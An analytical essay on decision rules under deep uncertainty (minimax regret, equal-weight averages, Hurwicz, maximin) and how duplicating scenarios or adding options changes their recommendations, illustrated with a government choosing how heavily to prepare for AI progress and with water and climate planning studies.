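If the plateau has weight p and its variants have shares w₁ and w₂ that add up to one, the variants get weights pw₁ and pw₂. If an option's payoffs in the variants are u₁ and u₂, they contribute p(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂) to its average. The sum in brackets is the option's payoff in the unsplit plateau, so the total stays the same.

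This idea is familiar in decision theory. In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey calculated how desirable a prospect is by dividing it into the ways it could come true and weighting the desirability of each by its probability given the prospect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of rain, whose desirability must be the same whether one divides the prospect by whether one goes to the beach or by the exact number of millimetres per hour.

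Joyce (2000) argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that every reasonable theory of rational choice must have this property. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility lacks it. Joyce explains that Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only if each outcome is described in enough detail to settle everything the decision maker cares about. Outcomes in real decisions are never described that fully. For example, "light preparation, followed by a plateau" leaves many details unspecified, and Jeffrey's rule allows its payoff of 80 to be an average over the different ways those details could turn out.

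The 80 in the original table therefore has to be the average over all the forms a plateau could take. If an analyst enters the payoff for a *typical* plateau and later splits it into forms that average 95, the ranking will change even if the plateau's weight is divided among them. I would call that a correction of the payoffs, since the first table was wrong.

Jeffrey's theory also has an axiom called Averaging, under which no prospect can be better than all the ways it could come true, or worse than all of them. Regret lacks this property, since the cautious option that always yields 50 has a regret of 50 in both variants but 0 in the merged scenario.

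Dividing a scenario's weight among its copies is a mistake when the weights multiply regrets in minimax regret. In Dominitz and Manski's weighted version of minimax regret, each scenario has a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs on the list. These degrees need not add up to one. The analyst multiplies each regret by the scenario's degree before looking for the largest. Suppose all three of the government's scenarios start with a degree of 1, and the analyst then lists the plateau four times with a degree of 1/4 each. The plateau regrets for heavy, light and staged preparation shrink from 60, 0 and 30 to 15, 0 and 7.5. The largest weighted regrets are then 15 for heavy, 60 for light and 20 for staged, so heavy preparation wins even though the scenarios themselves have not changed.

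Each copy of a scenario has to keep the full weight, because taking a maximum doesn't add the copies' weights together. Halpern and Leung (2018) follow the same principle for weights on probability distributions in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. If new information makes two distributions identical, the one that remains gets the larger of the two candidate weights, whereas probabilities would be added. This is consistent with *CSNP*, a note on British energy planning in which Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) say they can find no way to interpret weights on regrets as probabilities.

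### Where the first weights come from

Defenders of minimax regret have a good reply. Dividing weights keeps them consistent after the first list, but somebody still has to justify the weights on that list, and an arbitrary choice there can permanently affect the recommendation. Suppose one analyst starts with rapid progress, gradual progress and a plateau at a third each, and another starts with continued progress and a plateau at a half each. Even if both divide their weights correctly from then on, the first will always recommend staged preparation, and the second, who treats the two kinds of progress as equally likely, will always recommend light preparation.

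The principle of maximum entropy, a more sophisticated way of choosing neutral weights, has the same problem. It selects the most spread-out probabilities that fit what one knows, so with no information it gives every case on a finite list the same weight. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* reports that one of the main criticisms of the principle has been that its results depend on how one represents the possibilities.

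Each later split also requires a judgement about how to divide the scenario's weight. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) uses the example of a building: if you know only the total for a floor, you need a further rule to divide it among the rooms, and that rule is the prior. In the government's case, giving "plateau" a weight of one third doesn't determine how much of that third belongs to its first form. If the first form is three times as likely as the second, light preparation's average payoff in a plateau rises from 80 to 100. Its overall average is then 53.3, which is higher than staged preparation's.

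An analyst can avoid committing to any prior weights. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) requires that prior uncertainty about a claim stay the same when someone pools or divides the other categories. Its model meets this requirement with a "vacuous" prior, which represents having no opinion in advance. Such a prior may suit a statistician who is about to collect data, but a government can't calculate an average payoff from it.

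Sometimes no starting weights reproduce the minimax-regret choice. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios. The first option costs 4, 3 and 3, the second costs 0, 5 and 2, and the third costs 5, 0 and 0. Every scenario has an option that costs nothing, so the costs are also the regrets, and minimax regret selects the first option. For the first option to have a lower expected cost than the third, the first scenario needs a probability of at least 75%. But then the second option, which costs nothing in that scenario, has a much lower expected cost than either. Anderson and Zachary conclude that no probabilities would lead to the first option.

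The starting point matters more in some cases than in others. Halpern and Leung describe a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs and may have broken either one cupcake or ten. Continuing has a utility of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Checking first has a utility of 5,001 or −4,999, and going back has a utility of 0 either way. At even odds, checking is best by one point. At 51% for one broken cupcake the robot should continue, and at 51% for ten it should go back. Halpern and Leung consider having no idea which hypothesis is true very different from thinking them equally likely, and in this example the best choice depends on that difference.

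The government is in a better position because, if gradual progress keeps a weight of a third, staged preparation has the highest average as long as rapid progress has a probability between about 29% and 47%. Dent and colleagues recommend assigning probabilities, then varying them along with the scenarios and costs to see whether the preferred decision stays close to the best. This check doesn't justify the starting weights, but it shows how precisely they need to be justified. The two officials who gave rapid progress probabilities of 80% and 10% would still disagree, and they would be right to, because they have different views about AI, however the scenarios are laid out in a table.

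### Scoring the same future more than once

The payoffs so far have been exact, but in practice they come from models or expert judgement. If an analyst scores two copies of a scenario separately, the scores will differ slightly even though the futures are the same. Minimax regret then treats this noise as a real difference between variants and uses the regret from whichever copy has the largest.

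The effect grows with the number of copies. If the errors in the regrets are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the largest of two regrets is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, the largest of five 1.16, and the largest of ten 1.54. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points and only the regrets in the plateau scenario have errors. Staged preparation's true regret in that scenario is 30, and light preparation's largest regret is 60, in the rapid-progress scenario.

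| Times the analyst scores the plateau | Average upward error, in standard deviations | Staged preparation's largest plateau regret, on average | Chance that it exceeds 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 41 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 53 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 61 | 50% |

With ten copies, staged preparation falls behind light preparation about half the time, purely because of noise. Duplication invariance does not prevent this, because separately scored copies are no longer exact duplicates.

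Decision analysts call the same mechanism the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose estimate is too high. With three equally good options and errors of one standard deviation, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. For 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two standard deviations.

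The bias is smaller when the true values differ, because the errors then have less influence on which estimate is highest. After correcting a simulation mistake in their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that the bias declines more slowly than they had first reported. With three options one standard deviation apart, it is still 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported. Variants whose true regrets differ by less than the scoring error therefore show most of the drift that exact duplicates would.

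Repeated scoring makes an average with divided weights more accurate, because independent errors partly cancel out. Scoring the plateau ten times and giving each copy a tenth of its weight would reduce an error of 20 points in its payoff to about 6. A user of minimax regret can get the same benefit by averaging the copies' scores *before* calculating regrets. This is appropriate if the copies describe the same future, but if they are real variants, it merges them and can hide a shortfall such as the 70 points in the first plateau.

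Smith and Winkler propose a middle course. The analyst states in advance how much the true values are likely to vary and how accurate the estimates are, then uses Bayes' rule to pull extreme estimates back towards what was plausible beforehand. To apply this to scenario variants, the analyst would have to judge in advance how different two kinds of plateau are, but may have chosen minimax regret to avoid such judgements.

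## What a rule must give up to ignore duplicates

Minimax regret ignores exact duplicates, but the equal-weight average doesn't. How much this favours minimax regret depends on what a rule must give up to ignore duplicates.

### The argument from ignorance

Binmore bases his case against equal weights on complete ignorance. According to Gustafsson, Binmore asks why an ignorant person should accept a principle that treats duplicates as different scenarios with equal probability. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, considers more than a dozen conditions on decision rules and thinks that ignoring duplicates best captures the idea of complete ignorance.

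Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, adds that using equal weights means taking the list of scenarios as settled. He finds it odd that someone could be certain of the list while knowing nothing about how likely each scenario is. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to minimax regret, since a scenario missing from the list contributes no regret.

Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, reaches the opposite conclusion by deriving equal weights from two of the axioms behind expected utility. His derivation is for a person who knows which scenarios are possible but has no information about how plausible each one is. Binmore would presumably reply that nobody is in that position.

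In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) also rejects minimax regret, calling it a "non-starter" because its ranking of two options can depend on a third. He prefers a version of Hurwicz's rule. So even if his argument against equal weights succeeds, that alone doesn't justify minimax regret.

### Five conditions that cannot all hold

Gustafsson replies to Binmore with a short proof that the following conditions are inconsistent.

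- **Duplication invariance**: splitting a scenario into two duplicates doesn't change how two options rank.
- **Expansion consistency**: adding an option to the menu doesn't change how two other options rank.
- **Pairwise symmetry**: if there are only two options, and swapping the payoffs of two scenarios turns one option into the other, the options rank equally. This applies only when neither scenario is more probable than the other.
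- **Transitivity**: if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z.
- **Strong dominance**: an option that is at least as good as another in every scenario, and better in at least one, ranks higher.

Binmore considers the first four indispensable. He replaces strong dominance with a weaker requirement, that an option rank higher if it is better in *every* scenario. The proof needs strong dominance, which most people would also accept.

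1. Start with two scenarios. Option X pays 2 and 1, and option Y pays 1 and 2. By pairwise symmetry, they rank equally.
2. Split the second scenario into two duplicates, so that X pays 2, 1, 1 and Y pays 1, 2, 2. By duplication invariance, they still rank equally.
3. Add an option Z that pays 2, 2, 1. By expansion consistency, X and Y still rank equally.
4. Now remove X. Swapping the payoffs of the two outer scenarios turns Y into Z, so by pairwise symmetry Y and Z rank equally.
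5. Put X back. By expansion consistency, Y and Z still rank equally.
6. By transitivity, X and Z rank equally. But Z pays as much as X in the outer scenarios and more in the middle one, so strong dominance requires Z to rank higher.

The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* arrives at much the same contradiction by a slightly different route.

The proof uses pairwise symmetry twice, treating the first scenario as on a par with the whole of the second in step 1 and with half of the second in step 4. Nobody who assigns probabilities would accept both. If the two original scenarios have a probability of 1/2 each, the two duplicates of the second have 1/4 each. The expected payoffs are then 1.5 for X, 1.5 for Y and 1.75 for Z, so Z is best and the contradiction disappears. The theorem is about people who assign no probabilities, so it doesn't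 cover averages that divide a scenario's weight among its duplicates.

### What minimax regret gives up

The best payoff in each of Gustafsson's three scenarios is 2, so the regrets are easy to calculate.

| Option | Payoffs | Regrets | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Z | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Minimax regret ranks all three equally, although Z dominates X. The same can happen with the government's options. A wasteful version of staged preparation might have a payoff of 50 instead of 60 under gradual progress and the same payoffs as the ordinary version in the other scenarios. Its regrets would be 20, 10 and 30, so the two versions would tie with a maximum regret of 30.

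This failure is fairly mild. If one option is at least as good as another in every scenario, its regret is never higher, so minimax regret may rank the two equally but can't rank the worse one higher. An option that is better in every scenario has a smaller maximum regret, which is all Binmore asks for.

An obvious repair is to remove dominated options before applying the rule. Duplicating a scenario doesn't affect which options are dominated, so the repaired rule is still invariant to duplication. The removal also doesn't change the regret of the remaining options. In every scenario, some remaining option does at least as well as any dominated one, so the best payoffs stay the same. In Gustafsson's example, X is removed, and Y and Z tie.

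Bassett (2015) argues that a similar first step in the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's decision theory lacks motivation and may conflict with game theory. For minimax regret, the motivation seems clear enough, since the step breaks ties that arise only because the rule uses a single regret per option. Any conflict with game theory also matters less when the scenarios are states of the world rather than opponents who respond to the choice.

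The theorem still applies to the repaired rule, which fails expansion consistency. X and Y tie when they are the only options. Adding Z makes the rule reject X but still choose Y, which changes how X and Y rank.

### Options that nobody chooses

Even after dominated options are removed, minimax regret can rank two options differently depending on what else is on the menu. Denœux shows this with the investor's stocks. Minimax regret selected stock A, whose largest regret was 26, over stock B, whose largest regret was 27. Denœux then adds a stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 in the three economic scenarios. No other stock dominates it, because it has the highest payoff in the second scenario, where the previous best was 96. A's largest regret rises to 30 and B's stays at 27, so the investor switches to B. The new stock's own largest regret is 49, so it ranks below both.

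Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in some scenario, adding another option with suitable payoffs can make that option the minimax-regret choice. Suppose the government could also choose a crash programme with a payoff of 120 under rapid progress and zero otherwise.

| Option | Regret, rapid progress | Regret, gradual progress | Regret, plateau | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
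| Heavy preparation | 60 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Light preparation | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Staged preparation | 80 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

Adding the crash programme moves the government's choice from staged to heavy preparation, even though the government doesn't choose the crash programme. If the added option instead yields 140 in a plateau and −10 otherwise, the choice moves to light preparation. Under equal weights, neither addition changes the ranking of the original three options.

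An analyst who wants a particular answer can therefore get it under either rule, by padding the list of scenarios under equal weights or the menu under minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax regret to choose between firms' projects are open to this manipulation. They also note that their construction doesn't work if regret is the shortfall from the median payoff on the menu instead of the best.

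Menu dependence can also produce cycles. Suppose one option pays 2, 1 and 0 in three scenarios, another pays 0, 2 and 1, and another pays 1, 0 and 2. If a decision maker compares them two at a time by minimax regret, 2, 1, 0 beats 0, 2, 1, which beats 1, 0, 2, which beats 2, 1, 0. (With all three on the menu they tie, so the rule doesn't violate transitivity in Gustafsson's sense, which concerns rankings within one menu.)

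Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, mentions an argument by the economist Amartya Sen that polite people don't need expansion consistency, because their choices can sensibly depend on the menu. A guest who avoids taking the largest slice of cake will choose differently when a larger slice arrives. But Schwarz points out that the conflict between the five conditions arises whatever the decision maker values, even for someone who cares only about immediate pleasure and so can't appeal to politeness. The government is in a similar position if its payoffs already include everything it cares about.

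Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, takes a more sympathetic view and treats this kind of menu dependence as the behavioural mark of someone who perceives ambiguity. Anderson and Zachary summarise eight axioms of his that together imply minimax regret. Two of them replace the usual requirement that unchosen options be irrelevant:

- If all the existing options have the same outcome in every scenario, a new option doesn't change the decision unless the decision maker chooses it.
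- The same is true of a new option if, in each scenario, some existing option is at least as good.

Analysts can use the second of these as a check. A new option can change the choice between existing ones only if it beats all of their payoffs in at least one scenario. The crash programme does this under rapid progress, where it raises the best payoff from 60 to 120. A compromise between heavy and staged preparation would not raise the best payoff in any scenario, so adding it would not change the choice between the existing options.

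A minimax-regret choice often has the best expected payoff under some "least favourable" set of probabilities, but these need not be the chooser's beliefs. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) points out that they depend on which decision rules are available. They are a by-product of the calculation, unlike the two officials' probabilities, which expressed opinions about AI.

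### Regret without menu dependence

Anderson and Zachary prove that combining regrets in a different way can remove the dependence on the menu only by bringing back probabilities. Their Lemma 2 covers any menu of at least three options and any rule that minimises a continuous function of an option's regrets, provided that a higher regret never improves the option's score. If changes to a third option's payoffs never affect how two options rank, the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

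The main idea of the proof is simple:

1. Suppose a third option has the best payoff in some scenario, and raise that payoff by 10. The regrets of the other two options in that scenario both rise by 10, and their ranking has to stay the same.
2. This holds for every scenario and every amount, so adding the same numbers to both options' regrets never matters. Only the differences between their regrets do.
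3. Together with continuity, this forces the rule to rank options by a weighted sum of their regrets. The weights can't be negative, because a higher regret never helps, and dividing them by their total makes them add up to one.
4. Ranking by expected regret is the same as ranking by expected cost, just as average regret ranks options in the same order as average payoff.

Minimax regret fails at the first step. Adding the crash programme raises the regrets of heavy and staged preparation under rapid progress by 60 points each, from 0 and 20 to 60 and 80. The difference is still 20, but their largest regrets across scenarios go from 60 and 30 to 60 and 80, so heavy preparation now ranks above staged preparation instead of below it.

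Planners adopt minimax regret largely to avoid assigning probabilities, and Lemma 2 shows that they must accept menu dependence to do so. The lemma gives no reason to prefer equal probabilities to any others, though. The two officials could both use regret in this way and still disagree.

### Only the best and worst payoffs

Arrow and Hurwicz worked out which decision rules satisfy both duplication invariance and independence from the menu. As Denœux presents their axioms, choices from a small menu must agree with choices from a larger one, relabeling options or scenarios must not change the choice, nor must deleting a duplicate scenario, and a dominated option must not be chosen over the one that dominates it. Under some regularity assumptions, these axioms imply that only each option's best and worst payoffs can affect the choice.

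The blog post on Hurwicz's rule gives a short proof for three scenarios. Suppose one option yields 0, 0 and 100, and another yields 100, 100 and 0. Each yields the same value in the first two scenarios, so merging those scenarios doesn't change the ranking. The options then yield 0, 100 and 100, 0, which rank equally by symmetry. Since the order of the scenarios doesn't matter either, 0, 0, 100 ranks equally with 0, 100, 100. An option that yields 0, 100 and a value in between is at least as good as 0, 0, 100 and no better than 0, 100, 100, so it ranks equally with both, whatever its middle value.

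The argument also holds for longer lists. An option that yields 100 in 99 scenarios and 0 in one must rank equally with an option that yields 0 in 99 scenarios and 100 in one. On Binmore's argument, complete ignorance requires this seemingly absurd result, because the 99 scenarios might be a single future described 99 times.

Hurwicz's rule and maximin both fit Arrow and Hurwicz's result, but a scenario that gives no reason to prefer one option to another can change how they rank the options. Suppose the government lists an unrelated disaster in which every option has a payoff of 0. All three options now have a worst payoff of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Under Hurwicz's rule with α at one half, the scores change from 40, 40 and 50 to 30, 40 and 30, and the choice moves from staged to light preparation. The disaster adds nothing to any option's total payoff, and every option's regret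 in it is 0, so equal weights and minimax regret still select staged preparation.

This problem affects every rule that depends only on the best and worst payoffs. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 100, the analyst can add one scenario in which every option has a payoff of 0 and another in which every option has a payoff of 100. All the options then have the same best and worst payoffs, so they all tie.

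For Anderson and Zachary, a major attraction of minimax regret is that such a disaster can't decide everything. They also compared the rule with maximin on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. Because the scenarios are equally likely, the equal-weight average is the best possible rule in that set-up, and its average cost would be 0.325, only 0.004 lower than minimax regret's.

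Maskin argues for equal weights by proving that the equal-weight average is the only rule that ignores scenarios in which all options tie and also satisfies strong dominance, symmetry, independence from the menu, continuity and indifference to the scale of the payoffs. His conditions can't include duplication invariance, because the equal-weight average counts a duplicated scenario twice.

| Rule | Ignores duplicates | Ignores added options | Satisfies strong dominance | Ignores scenarios where all options tie |
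| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-weight average | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret without dominated options | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hurwicz | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Average with divided weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that every scenario has a positive probability and that adding a scenario doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. It is the only row without a "No" and the only one that requires the government to say how likely the scenarios are.

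### Looking for the right list

Defenders of equal weights can also reply that sensitivity to the list of scenarios would be harmless if there were one correct list. Gustafsson suggests how to define it. Two scenarios count as different if and only if some *possible* option has different outcomes in them, and outcomes count as the same only if reason requires indifference between them.

Gustafsson says "possible" instead of "available" to preserve expansion consistency. If only available options counted, adding an option could split a scenario in two, change the weights and reverse the ranking of two existing options. Adding the badly designed chip stockpile had this effect when the analyst deleted duplicates before averaging.

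But almost any split makes a difference to some possible option. The investor's stocks pay the same whether or not there is life on Mars, but a bet on life on Mars would not, so the two cases count as separate scenarios. Gustafsson admits that his proposal would therefore probably "explode" the number of scenarios. He leaves the problem open, because his aim was only to show that other rules share it.

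Schwarz thinks the results would be bad as well as unwieldy. If you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can bet £1 on whether the next one will be black, equal weights favour betting against black. This is because a raven can be a colour other than black in many ways, and some possible option distinguishes each of them. The government would face the same problem with a plateau, which can come about in many ways that somebody could bet on.

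Another rule ignores the scenarios and gives equal probability to each of an option's possible *outcomes*. Gustafsson shows that this fails too. In his example, X and Z can each lead to an outcome worth 1 or an outcome worth 2, so the rule would rank them equally even though Z dominates X.

Schwarz is more favourable to a proposal by the philosopher Roger White, which gives two possibilities equal probability if the evidence is neutral between them. This avoids the problem with the ravens, because 1,000 black ravens count as evidence. However, Schwarz points out that this is no longer a rule for people without probabilities, since following it means forming some. An analyst who follows it has to judge how well the evidence supports each scenario, and that judgement would also be enough to divide the weights when a scenario splits.

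### How far the theorem helps equal weighting

Gustafsson's theorem shows that sensitivity to duplicates isn't enough to reject equal weighting, because every rule for complete ignorance violates at least one of the five conditions. His further conclusion, that every plausible rule is sensitive to duplicates, follows only for someone who would rather give up duplication invariance than any of the other four. Schwarz notes that philosophers have contested several of them, including strong dominance, which some think risk-averse people may violate.

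Schwarz himself goes further. He doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities, and considers all rules that do without them terrible. In his example, you are offered a bet on a discarded plastic bag in a park. You lose a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, and otherwise you win a million pounds. Under maximin, you should refuse. But the example doesn't count against minimax regret, under which you should accept, because the largest regret from accepting is a penny and the largest from refusing is a million pounds.

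Once dominated options are set aside, minimax regret gives up independence from the menu. This seems somewhat better than giving up duplication invariance. Listing the plateau scenario again adds no information, whereas a crash programme that would yield 120 under rapid progress is a new fact about what the government could achieve. An analyst can also require that every option on the menu be one the government could carry out. The advantage of minimax regret is smaller than it looks, because it covers only exact duplicates, which an analyst who uses equal weights can delete by hand.

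The choice of rule therefore depends largely on whether the list of options or the list of scenarios is more arbitrary. A finance ministry choosing between three costed bills has fixed options but loosely defined scenarios, so it has some reason to prefer minimax regret. If a think tank invents its policy options as freely as its scenarios, minimax regret would only replace one kind of arbitrariness with another.

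## Computer experiments that change the scenario set

Two analysts who study the same problem often sample different futures, or sample some parts of the range more densely than others. Their scenario lists rarely differ only by exact duplicates. Researchers in water and climate planning have used computer models to score options against many different scenario sets and compare the results.

### The Lake Problem

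*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard hypothetical test case called the Lake Problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake in each of the next 100 years. Cutting pollution costs money, but too much pollution pushes the lake past a critical threshold. The study compares 4,611 options, each a complete schedule of yearly releases. It gives each option separate scores for economic utility, highest phosphorus concentration, and reliability (how often pollution stays below the threshold).

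A scenario is a combination of five uncertain inputs, such as how fast the lake naturally removes pollution. The researchers drew 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each, 18,000 scenarios in all, using three designs. Uniform sets cover the whole range of plausible combinations evenly. Targeted sets run from the worst conditions to the best. Diverse sets cluster around four very different futures, much as climate scientists use many models for each of a few emissions pathways.

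They then scored every option on every set with the eleven rules from their 2018 comparison, which include minimax regret and the equal-weight average. To compare the rankings from two scenario sets, they used Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of options are in the same order in both rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.7 means that 85% of pairs are in the same order.

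Scores from different designs generally differed by more than 10%, but for most rules the rankings barely changed. The number of scenarios in a set had little effect on the rankings. Scores differed most between the diverse sets and the other two designs, because clusters can miss whole levels of performance.

The government's table shows that scores can change a lot without changing the ranking, which depends on whether a change favours some options over others. If the analyst adds a disaster in which every option has a payoff of 0, the equal-weight averages fall from 43.3, 46.7 and 50 to 32.5, 35 and 37.5. Every score drops by 25% and the ranking stays the same. Listing the plateau twice changes the scores by only about 10% on average, but light preparation overtakes staged preparation.

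### Minimax regret against averages

The Lake Problem provides no evidence that minimax regret produces more stable rankings than the equal-weight average. Rankings did change noticeably under undesirable deviations and under skewness and peakedness, two measures of the shape of an option's results. Maximax rankings were also unstable when the payoff was reliability, because nearly every option reaches 100% reliability in some favourable scenario and a tiny change can break the resulting ties. McPhail and colleagues found that most other rules ranked the options very similarly whichever design they used.

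The doctoral thesis *Towards a better understanding of scenarios and robustness* (McPhail, 2020) also compared several rules on a single set of 100 Lake Problem scenarios. Minimax regret and the equal-weight average ranked the options similarly. If the two rules agree that closely on every set, their rankings must be about equally stable across sets.

To test the effect of chance in sampling, McPhail's thesis reports an experiment with five sets of 20 scenarios, all drawn by the same method, in which a custom rule scored the options. The scores typically differed by about 30% between sets, and tau ranged from about 0.7 to 1. So even when analysts agree on the range and the sampling method, chance can put up to about 15% of pairs of options in a different order. The scores were much closer together with 100 scenarios per set.

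A planner has to choose one option, and tau is a poor guide to whether the top-ranked option stays the same. Tau is calculated from all pairs of options. With 4,611 options there are more than ten million pairs, and the best two options are only one of them.

The experiment also doesn't test what happens when an analyst duplicates only one future. The diverse sets contain many near-copies of four futures, but if the four clusters are about the same size, each future keeps about a quarter of the weight. The sets are longer than most lists written by hand, so one duplicate would matter less. McPhail and colleagues report that studies built on coherent stories about the future usually have three to nine scenarios, while those that sample a model have between about 100 and 15,000.

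A short menu can be much less stable. McPhail and colleagues describe an experiment by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau on airport planning, in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range. But *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) gives a British electricity example in which equal weighting leads to nearly the same recommended capacity on five scenarios as on all 19.

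### Scenario sets that look neutral

Water planners often call an analysis "scenario neutral" if it samples possible futures evenly and leaves judgements about likelihood until later. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (Quinn et al., 2020) tested this on the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of users hold rights to a limited supply of water. The study compared four scenario designs. One sampled evenly around recent history, one followed climate projections, one followed reconstructions of the distant past, and the last sampled evenly across the whole range of the other three.

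The designs disagreed about which water users were most vulnerable and which uncertain factors mattered most. According to Cook's 2020 summary in *Eos*, a geoscience magazine, the distribution of shortages and the choice of factors to monitor could both vary starkly. This doesn't contradict the Lake Problem result, because the rankings that changed were of water users, not policies. But it shows that a planner could protect the wrong people or watch for the wrong warning signs even if the ranking of policies stayed the same.

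Reed (2020), one of the study's co-authors, traces the problem to the usual assumption that factors are uniform and independent in the commentary *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*. Uniform sampling gives every part of a range the same weight, so somebody still has to decide where the range ends. Assuming independence also affects the weights. Suppose an AI analyst combines good or bad chip supply with good or bad research progress to make four scenarios. Equal weights give each scenario a quarter, but if the money that buys chips also pays for research, the two mixed scenarios should get less.

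Minimax regret doesn't use those weights, but a very unlikely combination can still decide the choice if it has the largest regret. Widening the range adds more extreme scenarios, which can immediately change a minimax-regret choice, whereas adding scenarios in the middle of the range changes averages more. Cook reports that Quinn and colleagues recommend analysing several competing designs, which seems right under either rule.

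Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, let the options change along with the scenario set. They studied how to manage reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. For each group of climate scenarios, a search algorithm looked for designs that would work acceptably across the group. The resulting designs differed in important ways between groups.

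The scenarios in their study affected which designs the planners would ever see, which is a stronger effect than reordering a fixed list. The result is weaker in that it doesn't show how a single list of designs would have been reordered. Geressu and colleagues note that most robustness measures respond to scenarios in which the system performs badly, so a few of these can drive the results. Anderson and Zachary likewise conclude that a small number of scenarios typically determines a minimax choice. Planners who doubt the climate models behind those few scenarios therefore have good reason to doubt the design.

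### One hundred climate-economy models

Economists have applied minimax regret to climate policy for years, often by varying a few numbers inside a single model. The review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) gives the example of Iverson (2012), who varied how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how much damage warming does, and how much weight environmental goals receive. In July 2026, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues varied the structure of the model in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*.

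They built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population, income and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world could start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each structure, they found the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that structure were correct. These 100 paths are the options and the 100 structures are the scenarios in which each path is tested, so the full table has 10,000 payoffs.

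Minimax regret selects a path that reaches zero emissions in 2050, earlier than about 80% of the candidates. Across the 100 scenarios, peak warming on this path averages 2.2°C and is at most 2.6°C, compared with a maximum of 5°C across all candidate paths.

The reason is that cutting too little is much worse than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than is ideal produces four times as much regret on average as emitting that much less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets, which decide the result, come from scenarios with a damage estimate by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in which warming slows economic growth and the losses build up over time. In these scenarios the researchers also had to limit the model's output by hand, because it implied that warming would eventually make some cold countries thousands of times richer.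 They capped the gains at 500% of a country's baseline income in any year. Under minimax regret, a judgement like this cap can matter more than anything in the other scenarios.

Each of the 100 scenarios is already a merger, because Rennels and colleagues average welfare over many possible parameter values within each structure. If every set of parameter values were its own scenario, the largest regrets would be at least as high, and the minimax regret choice might change.

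### What equal weights would have chosen

Rennels and colleagues also computed a path that maximises average welfare, with equal weights on all 100 structures. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years after the minimax-regret path, and they attribute the gap to moving from averages to regret. This is doubtful, because the candidate with the lowest *average* regret also reached zero in 2050, the same year as the minimax-regret path.

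Because average regret and average payoff give the same ranking, the equal-weight average would also have selected that 2050 path from the 100 candidates. The slower path wasn't one of those candidates. It came from a separate search over all possible paths. If that search had the same constraints, the slower path must have at least as high an average welfare as the 2050 one. The two averages might be very close, or the slower path might have made most of its cuts early and left a small remainder for decades. The constraints may also have differed. The study limits how many tonnes the world can cut each year, and a path designed for all the scenarios might have to stay within that limit in the scenario with the highest emissions. In any case, replacing the average with a maximum can't explain the whole thirty-year gap.

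The structures overlap heavily, since any two that differ only in their climate model share the other three parts. But even if the two climate models were interchangeable, the duplication would not change the equal-weight average, because every scenario would appear exactly twice.

The damage estimates are less balanced. Two of the five come from Howard and Sterner, who published several versions of the results from a single analysis of earlier studies. With equal weights, that analysis gets 40% of the weight and the other three estimates get 20% each. Counting it once would give each source 25%, including the growth-damage estimate that produces the highest regrets. Minimax regret would probably choose the same path either way, because the Howard and Sterner scenarios don't produce the highest regrets.

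The study also avoids the menu dependence that affected the government's choice when it added a crash programme. It measures regret in each scenario against the best path for that scenario, regardless of which candidates are listed, so adding a candidate does not change the regrets of the existing ones.

### Weighting related models by similarity

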